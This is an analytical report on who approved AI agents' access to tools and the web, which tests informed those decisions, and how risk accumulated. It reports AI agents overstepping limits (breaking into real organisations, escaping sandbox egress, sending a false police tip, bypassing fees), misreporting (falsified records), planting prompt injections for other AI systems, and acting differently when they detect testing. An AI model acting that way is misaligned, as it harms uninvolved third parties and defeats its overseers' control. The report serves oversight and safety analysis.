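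Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case it described, Rijo reports. This is a necessary first test but a weak one, because the developers already knew the cases. If there were 20 cases, a perfect score would still be compatible with a tool that misses about one new case in seven. A tool that blocked every form submission would also have stopped the police tip, but would make most tests of computer use pointless. To show that the tools are reliable, Anthropic would need to publish how often they miss misconduct that their developers had not seen and how often they interrupt legitimate work.

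Сизов takes the episode as evidence that Anthropic did not know in real time what its models were doing. The facts support this criticism, since Anthropic found most of the cases by reading old records. The suspension at least addresses the criticism directly, because Anthropic has stopped creating new cases of this kind in its evaluations until it can watch them as they happen.

### What tests lose without the live web

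Without live access, evaluators can use saved pages or build simulated sites. Saved pages are enough to test whether a model can find and understand information. They are much worse for testing how it acts, because the model can't submit a saved form or log in through a saved login page. A simulated site can respond like a real one, and evaluators could build one for each of Anthropic's four categories, such as a database with a fee that can be bypassed. This would be a version of the tripwire test that WebGPT's developers proposed.

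Simulations can only test situations that someone has thought of. A person designing a test of everyday browsing would probably not have included a homicide tip line, but Claude came across one because the real web is so varied. Evaluators can recover part of that variety by copying a random sample of real sites and making the copies interactive, but this is expensive and the copies will have faults that a model may notice.

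A model that notices it is being evaluated may behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied situations much like Anthropic's cases, in which an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use.

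Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its results depended on what it thought the evaluation was for. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted results substantially in opposite directions, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might bypass a restriction that it would respect in real use.

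These results suggest that artificial tests may make models look worse than they are. That error is safer than the opposite one, but it could lead a developer to hold back a model that would have behaved well or train it against a problem that exists mainly in tests. Hsu and Arnesen did not compare live websites with copies, however, so their study cannot show how much the change will distort Anthropic's results. The models were also working on tasks whose purpose they could misread. A model that correctly guesses that a test is about safety may instead look better than it is.

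Anthropic has reason to worry about either error. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released a month after the suspension. In 43 per cent of the records from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

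Offline evaluations make that missing estimate more important. If every website in Anthropic's tests is a copy, a model that assumes sites are fake will be right in every test but wrong once customers use it. Anthropic wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published on 13 November, that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Its written principles for Claude advise the model to "behave as if the consequences may be real", which would prevent this mistake if Claude reliably did so, but the summer's incidents showed that it did not.

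The suspension was probably the right decision, even though it makes Anthropic's tests less realistic. The live tests caused problems for a university, a state agency and a police department that had not agreed to take part. Anthropic can partly make up for the lost realism by building better simulations, comparing their results with records of real use, and testing on live sites whose owners have consented. Limiting Claude to reading pages on other sites would have prevented the false tip, but a model that only reads can still get around a fee.

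## Who made the decisions, and under which rules

Anthropic announced its October suspension without naming the people who decided on it. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks with rules on who must approve a dangerous model, but those rules mainly concern catastrophic risks. In the nine cases, many of the important choices came from researchers setting up a sandbox, product teams choosing a default or customers changing a setting.

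### OpenAI's approval route

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before a release, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the planned safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) has also said the committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns.

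The advisory group has little independence from the leaders it advises. Those leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and can make decisions without it. The board is therefore the first real check on the chief executive.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can apply to a new tool for an existing model, because it covers "significant new features" that make the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI published findings under the framework for Operator and for its web research agent, deep research, as it did for new models. The framework also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. It lists limits on internet access, tools, login details and memory among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model.

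Its main limitation is its high threshold for harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A leak of a million users' emails by a browser agent would probably fall well below that threshold.

Evaluations are also largely outside the approval route. Under the framework, staff are supposed to test models that almost never refuse and have the best available tools, but it has no separate step for approving a test's network connections. The framework's security rules call for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, which might cover installing a package service but is less likely to cover the settings for one test. If it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the advisory group decides, but only if someone asks it to.

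In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's leaders decide what counts as adequate, so the rule constrains them less than it first appears to.

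Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. She also reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody had been monitoring the research model that attacked Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability will fail when the developer underestimates a model's capability.

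Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI's preparedness team, which supports this process, still exists. Constantin wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that the Financial Times had reported the team's disbandment in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI says the team remains. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, still uses the framework's categories and thresholds and has a separate section on internal use.

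### Anthropic's approval route

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies on Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's experts draft each report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

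The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing its risks with those that other developers already impose. The extra check is sensible here, because any company in a race can make that argument. Even if the rule had existed in 2025, it probably would not have applied to Claude for Chrome. Anthropic did mention that competing browser agents were appearing, but the rule concerns catastrophic risk.

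GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model.

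The policy covers internal use more explicitly than tools. Risk Reports must include any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and at a minimum any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks are significantly greater. Staff may therefore have used the model for weeks before outsiders learn of it.

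Giving an existing model a new tool does not by itself trigger a review, but Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with what it has published or to report any changes. A decision to connect Claude to more of the company's systems might therefore appear in the next Risk Report, up to six months later.

The policy has no specific step for checking the network in an evaluation. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, but this review would be unlikely to reveal an open connection in a partner's test environment. The policy also wouldn't cover a false tip to the police, because it is limited to risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

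### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Its February 2025 version made internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council responsible for approving Google's response. In September 2025 Google extended its safety reviews beyond public releases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A new tool matters under this framework mainly if it gives the model meaningful new capabilities.

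Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, a leadership team decides whether to release a model. Meta limits access to a core research team if a model poses a "high" risk and stops development if the risk is "critical", so the framework covers some internal use. xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, relies partly on benchmark scores and provides for "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. Both companies organise their rules around models and severe outcomes, and neither sets out a separate approval process for each new tool.

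### Who decided in practice

The table compares the formal reviews with the people who set or changed a model's access. "Not disclosed" means the developer has not publicly identified a review or decision-maker, though one may have existed.

| Case | Formal review | Who set or changed access in practice | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 2021 | Not disclosed | The research team, which chose the browser's commands | Who gave final approval |
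| ChatGPT plugins, 2023 | Red-teaming before launch | OpenAI for its own tools, outside companies for their plugins, and users who switched them on | Who approved the launch |
| Computer use and browser agents, 2024–26 | Anthropic kept its first model at Level 2; OpenAI tested Operator under its framework | Product teams, customers who built on the models, and users who chose sites and approved actions | Who approved each release, and what attack rate would have stopped it |
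| ChatGPT agent and memory, 2025–26 | The Safety Advisory Group recommended High safeguards for biology | OpenAI, which withheld memory, and users who connected their accounts | Who decided about memory, and why OpenAI later allowed it in ChatGPT Work |
| Codex and Claude Code, 2025–26 | Not disclosed for the default settings | Product teams, business administrators, users and, later, AI reviewers | Who approved the change to automatic approval |
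| Claude Mythos, 2026 | A 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, and a published risk assessment | Anthropic's staff, who gave the model access for their work | Who could approve the most sensitive access |
| OpenAI's research sandbox, 2026 | Not disclosed | Staff who set network rules for each task, and on-call staff who let a suspicious run continue | Who accepted the package service's internet connection |
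| Hacking evaluations, 2026 | AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models; Anthropic's review is not disclosed | AISI's staff deliberately; Anthropic and Irregular by mistake | Who had to check Anthropic's connection, and who accepted the risk at AISI |
| Anthropic's internal evaluations, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Anthropic, which first allowed live access and then suspended it | Who made either decision |

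Formal reviews are most visible where a developer was releasing a product or assessing a powerful model, and least visible in the two cases where models broke into real organisations. In those two cases, access depended on network settings, and the people responsible for those settings may not have seen them as a decision about the model. OpenAI varied these settings by task, so a senior reviewer who approved the general design might not have known what a particular agent could reach.

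An official description can also be accurate and still miss the problem. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance document that listed "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" among its security measures. Egress means outgoing connections. By 26 May, agents had already used a flaw in the package service to get around this restriction and reach the internet.

For products, people outside the lab make some of the decisions after any formal review is over. OpenAI can assess Codex with its internet access off, and a business administrator can later allow every site for a whole team. The administrator knows their own company's systems better than OpenAI does, but probably knows much less about how the model behaves under attack. None of the frameworks requires customers to repeat the developer's safety review when they change such a setting.

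### What the law adds

Laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to document their risk management and report serious incidents. They generally don't require companies to get a regulator's permission before giving a model a new tool.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, deals with tools most directly. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter lists access to tools and the level of human oversight as sources of systemic risk, separate from a model's capabilities and tendencies. A developer that follows the chapter therefore has to consider a model's tools as well as its capabilities.

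OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign, though the Act still applies to it. Under the Act, the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI says it will update its report on a model if new integrations with its own systems materially increase the risk, though OpenAI decides whether an increase is material. This commitment comes closer than either company's voluntary framework to treating a new tool as a reason for a new assessment. For the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks, which adds another formal body to the decision process.

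The code sets different deadlines for an initial report to the EU's AI Office:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

It is less clear how these duties apply to research models. The Act's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the EU market, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

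California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models before releasing them. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

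SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but much higher than the known harm in any of the nine cases. The law's list of reportable incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident in which agents at OpenAI falsified their records might meet that description, but the false police tip almost certainly would not.

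New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. After amendments, the act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet apply during the 2026 incidents. The reporting deadline is useful only once a company knows about an incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its break-ins.

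State officials have also changed what OpenAI's directors may consider. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when they decide safety and security questions. This could matter if a dispute over access reached the board, but it would not affect a researcher who configures a sandbox.

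### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

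The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need a new AI law. It can act if a company's public claims about its safeguards mislead consumers, which could make those claims more important. It can also demand internal records that might answer some of the questions in the table. But the FTC usually acts after a problem has occurred. Many people affected by these incidents, such as the programmer AISI's agent tried to deceive, were also not the developers' customers. The FTC had not announced any findings by early December.

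### Company judgement or outside approval

The practical argument for leaving decisions with companies is that they know their systems best and can act quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring its board to approve evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. A regulator would probably find it even harder to keep up. OpenAI argues that more frequent releases require tests it can repeat at scale, and it asks its advisory group to disrupt work as little as possible. Coding agents alone involve thousands of small choices about access each day, and no outside body could review them all.

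Companies' voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI. And a public body will not necessarily judge access better than a company. AISI is part of the UK government and has no product to sell, yet it gave hacking agents open internet access by default and failed to reconsider this as the models improved.

Anthropic itself says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers. These third parties would decide which companies had to justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments were good enough. Anthropic suggests national regulation, with countries coordinating their standards, and independent auditors in the meantime.

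Its reasoning is that no single company can make the industry safe, and that a company that slows down alone may lose its influence. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, requires extra computing, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that this will reduce profit margins. A shared requirement would impose similar costs on competitors.

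OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, a judgment it makes itself. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The incidents strengthen the case for outside scrutiny, because companies misjudged their own models and test environments. Whether approval would have helped depends on what the approver examined, and approval based on documents could create confidence without making anyone safer. Someone who read OpenAI's description of its sandboxes in May would have found a reasonable security policy. To discover the problem, they would have needed to test the package service or read the agents' records.

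Outside approval seems most practical for a small number of high-risk decisions, such as connecting a model to the live internet with its hacking safeguards turned off. Evaluators make that choice far less often than users approve a command, and a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part. METR's staff are due to get the kind of access to Anthropic's systems that such an approver would need. The announced arrangement lets them publish their analysis but gives them no power to stop a run.

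## Which tests decided access, and how risk accumulated

An outside approver with the power to stop a run would still have to know which test results justify stopping it. The nine cases give little guidance on this, because developers ran many tests before widening access but rarely said beforehand what score would have made them hold back.

### Four kinds of test

Dangerous capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Prompt injection tests measure how often an attacker can take control of a model through the content it reads. Unwanted action tests check for harm the model does without an attacker, such as deleting the wrong files. Sandbox tests check whether an environment blocks what its designers meant it to block.

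In the table, "missing" means that the developer published no result, though it may have run a test privately.

| Kind of test | Threshold fixed in advance | Informed a judgement | Missing when access began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Claude's computer use, Operator, ChatGPT agent | GPT-4 before plugins | WebGPT |
| Prompt injection | None published | Plugins, Operator, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome | Claude's computer use beta, MCP, ChatGPT's memory |
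| Unwanted action | None published | Operator, Claude Code's auto mode, Mythos Preview | WebGPT, OpenAI's research model |
| Sandbox strength | None published | OpenAI's offline training environment | OpenAI's package service, Anthropic's hacking evaluations |

Only the dangerous capability tests had published thresholds, and the results were often too close to the threshold to show whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic applied Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI applied High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, though neither company had established that its model had crossed the threshold. This was the cautious choice, but it means the companies relied on judgement even where a threshold existed. Both still released their models with tools.

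For prompt injection, developers published precise attack success rates but no pass mark. A pass mark might not have helped much, because the rate depends heavily on the attacker. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Nasr, Carlini and 12 colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its own rules). Their attackers could revise an attack many times, and they beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the defences' designers had originally reported rates near zero. In a competition with a $20,000 prize fund, 500 human participants defeated all 12. A developer that required, for example, a rate below 5 per cent on the original tests would have accepted most of these defences. A useful pass mark would have to specify the attacker as well as the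 score, including how many attempts the attacker gets and what they know about the defences.

A model can also resist attackers well and still behave recklessly. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said the model had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark. The Decoder puts the attackers' success rate at 2.6 per cent after 15 attempts. The next month, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, with nobody attacking it. The institute reported that the model also tried to plant prompt injections in places where it reasoned that other people's AI systems might follow them.

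Anthropic had also tested Mythos 5's own conduct and found it roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, so those tests gave little warning of what happened in July.

Tests of unwanted action are useful for comparing models, but it is hard to say what score would be good enough. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports a test that started each model partway through a response written for it. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of cases, against 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview got around a restriction in fewer than one response in 10,000. Even at that low rate, a company whose staff generated a million responses a day could see up to 100 such cases in that time.

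Anthropic's overall risk rating is the same kind of judgement. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 system card that it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. It released the model with the higher rating and has not said what rating would have prevented the release.

Sandbox strength should be the easiest of the four to assess, at least for a test meant to be offline, because a machine either can or can't reach the internet. Anthropic had run hacking evaluations since February 2025, most of them supposedly offline. After the July incidents, it acknowledged that carefully checking every connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

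OpenAI's containers contacted only a service they had permission to use, so OpenAI needed a more demanding test. AISI's environment might well have passed an ordinary sandbox test, because no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. All the harmful activity went through a connection that AISI had opened on purpose. Testers therefore need to examine what a model can do through permitted connections, as well as whether it can bypass the restrictions on others.

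### What other developers disclose

The companies in these cases publish more than most. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, looking for 45 items about each, eight of them about safety.

The researchers found no information for 135 of the index's 240 safety entries. Safety entries make up 18 per cent of the index but about 59 per cent of its gaps. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. They found documented sandboxing for only nine.

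Only four of the 30 agents had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most other developers with any safety documents relied on tests of the underlying model, which leave out the effects of its tools, memory and approval rules. This gap matters more because 20 of the agents support MCP, which lets customers connect tools that the developer never tested with the agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging".

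An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, but the developer may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies replied with substantive comments. The index also covers only products that anyone can use, so it would have excluded OpenAI's research model and Mythos Preview. It does not cover the test environments of developers, their partners or AISI, where the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

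### How tools combine

A developer that tests each tool separately will miss dangers that require two of them. If a model already has *k* tools, adding another creates *k* new pairs to check. The total number of pairs among *n* tools is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

The landlord's model described earlier had three tools (search, code execution and email), which make three pairs. Adding a memory folder creates three more pairs. With memory and search, the model could leak a tenant's address in a query or save a malicious instruction from a web page. With memory and email, it could email the address to a stranger. With memory and code execution, a faulty program could overwrite the landlord's records.

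A model with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools, and one more tool adds another 20. Some attacks need three tools, and the number of new groups of three grows faster, because adding a tool to *k* existing ones creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 new groups of three but only *k* new pairs. Nobody is likely to test every combination by hand.

A more practical method is to sort tools by what they allow. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Together, these let an attacker steal the data through prompt injection, and removing any one of them prevents this.

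ChatGPT agent had all three when a user connected Gmail. OpenAI turned memory off, which removed one source of private data, but the inbox was another. The company therefore still relied on the model's resistance to prompt injection, its own monitors and the user's confirmations.

A single tool can be dangerous if it gives a model access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. An email account provides all three. Willison also cites an MCP server for GitHub that could read bug reports from strangers, open private code and publish changes. Counting tools or pairs of tools would not reveal this danger. He points out that companies usually respond to such attacks by blocking the way data gets out, which they cannot do when users have combined the tools themselves.

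The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison acknowledges. An injected instruction could also delete files or place an order. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the last condition to include changing anything or communicating externally. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

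- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, Meta says that a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent.

One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads any website and fills in forms. It complies with the rule because it runs in a sandboxed browser without saved logins and receives little private information. Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. The 2026 incidents support his objection, and they happened without an attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5 was browsing random pages and could submit forms when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. AISI's agents could read and write on the open internet, and they targeted real people. As far as the incident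 report shows, their environment held none of AISI's sensitive data.

These cases show that a developer could follow the rule and still have a serious incident. They don't refute the rule, because Meta says it does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

The rule applies to one session at a time, but a memory planted in one session lasts into later ones, so a developer would have to count persistent memory as untrusted input. Human supervision is also a weak exception to the rule if people approve most of what they see. Meta acknowledges that a user might confirm a warning blindly, and in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, only 13.6 per cent of testers refused the dangerous command.

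A model with open web access may also acquire tools that nobody gave it. To publish its malicious package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, and for that it needed an email address. The email provider it tried required a phone number. Mythos 5 looked for a free number, then tried several ways to get money for one, and finally found another email provider that let it register. A list of the model's tools made at the start of the run would not have included an email account.

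### Small rates and large numbers

Suppose an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are rarely independent. A single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a desktop without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 79 per cent after eight attempts. VentureBeat reports that it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6 per cent, probably because attacks worked easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. The 63 per cent figure may therefore be too high for an attacker who keeps repeating similar attacks on one target, and too low for one who learns from each failure.

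The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Anthropic first found break-ins in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, we should expect about four more in another 100,000 runs under the same conditions, with about a 1.4 per cent chance of none. This too assumes the runs are independent, which is doubtful because four of the six break-ins hit the same company.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate, but the two figures measure different things. AISI gave its agents internet access in every run. Anthropic's total covers runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, and the company has not said how many had a working connection. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's agents all worked on versions of one hard challenge, sometimes with faulty instructions,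 whereas Anthropic's review covered a much wider range of tests. Anthropic's total also leaves out the fourth incident, which the company found later.

The mix of models also affects the comparison. Nine of AISI's 10 such runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic, and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models together had none in 44 runs. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, the same rate would have produced about 26 such runs instead of 10. A fair comparison between the two organisations would need the same model, task, instructions and network connection.

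### Three ways risk grew

Developers increased risk by adding tools, by giving stronger models the same access as earlier ones, and by relaxing their checks after long periods when nothing seemed to go wrong.

The best evidence about tools comes from tests of the same model in different environments. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a desktop, the attacker usually succeeded eventually. In a real incident, OpenAI's package service gave agents both a route to the internet and a place to leave messages for one another. But the number of tools is a poor measure of risk. Claude sent the false police tip using only a browser, and an agent with ten tools for reading public documents would probably be safer.

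In the clearest case, AISI kept access unchanged for a stronger model, relying on a risk judgement made for earlier models. With Mythos 5, AISI saw autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world" for the first time. OpenAI's package service may be another case of a stronger model with unchanged access.

A stronger model is not always more dangerous. GPT-6 Astra did not attack OpenAI's decoy targets, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in more than half of the tests. Training affects what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do, so a developer should retest existing access whenever it changes the model.

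Habit is harder to measure, but it appears in the behavior of Claude Code users, Anthropic's staff and the company itself. Users refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Staff gave Mythos Preview wider access and checked on it less because it was usually reliable. Willison said Anthropic made auto mode the default because the company was very confident in it. Anthropic also had test results to support that decision, so it would be unfair to attribute it to habit alone.

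Uneventful use provides some evidence of safety, but little about rare failures. If one run in 23,500 goes badly wrong, a team that carries out 1,000 runs has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing no problem, so a clean record is almost as likely at that rate as it would be if the true rate were zero. A clean record may also mean that nobody checked. Claude broke into a real company's systems in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

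These causes can reinforce each other. At AISI, habit probably helped the old access carry over to a much stronger model.

### The case for small steps

Jacob Hilton and Anthropic both defended gradual access on the grounds that it reveals faults while the stakes are still low. During the Claude for Chrome pilot, for example, Anthropic improved its safeguards before opening the extension to more people. The new safeguards helped all four models in the November 2025 test. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, they cut the success rate of attacks from 12.0 to 2.4 per cent, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's first ChatGPT browser also failed in a fairly harmless way, by reproducing paywalled articles. The defence is strongest if the developer would eventually grant the access anyway, because refusing a small step would then only postpone the problem.

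A small step helps only if someone looks for faults and is willing to stop. OpenAI had early warnings about its agents in May 2026, but a month later its on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

Faults found in one setting also don't reliably predict faults in another. In September 2026, Anthropic thought the misconduct in its hacking tests was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, in many cases during everyday browsing tasks. These cases were much milder, so the prediction may still hold for serious attacks, but Claude's tendency to get around obstacles was not limited to hacking.

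When access grows in small steps, developers may also be tempted to compare each grant only with the one before. Adding a tenth tool may look like the same decision as adding a third, but it creates nine new pairs of tools to check instead of two. A developer can counter this by reviewing the agent's total access at each step and deciding beforehand what result would lead it to remove a tool.

Anthropic set a condition of this kind in October, but only for restoring live internet access to its evaluations. Rijo reports that the company's new monitoring must first prove reliable, but Anthropic has not published the detection rate it would accept.
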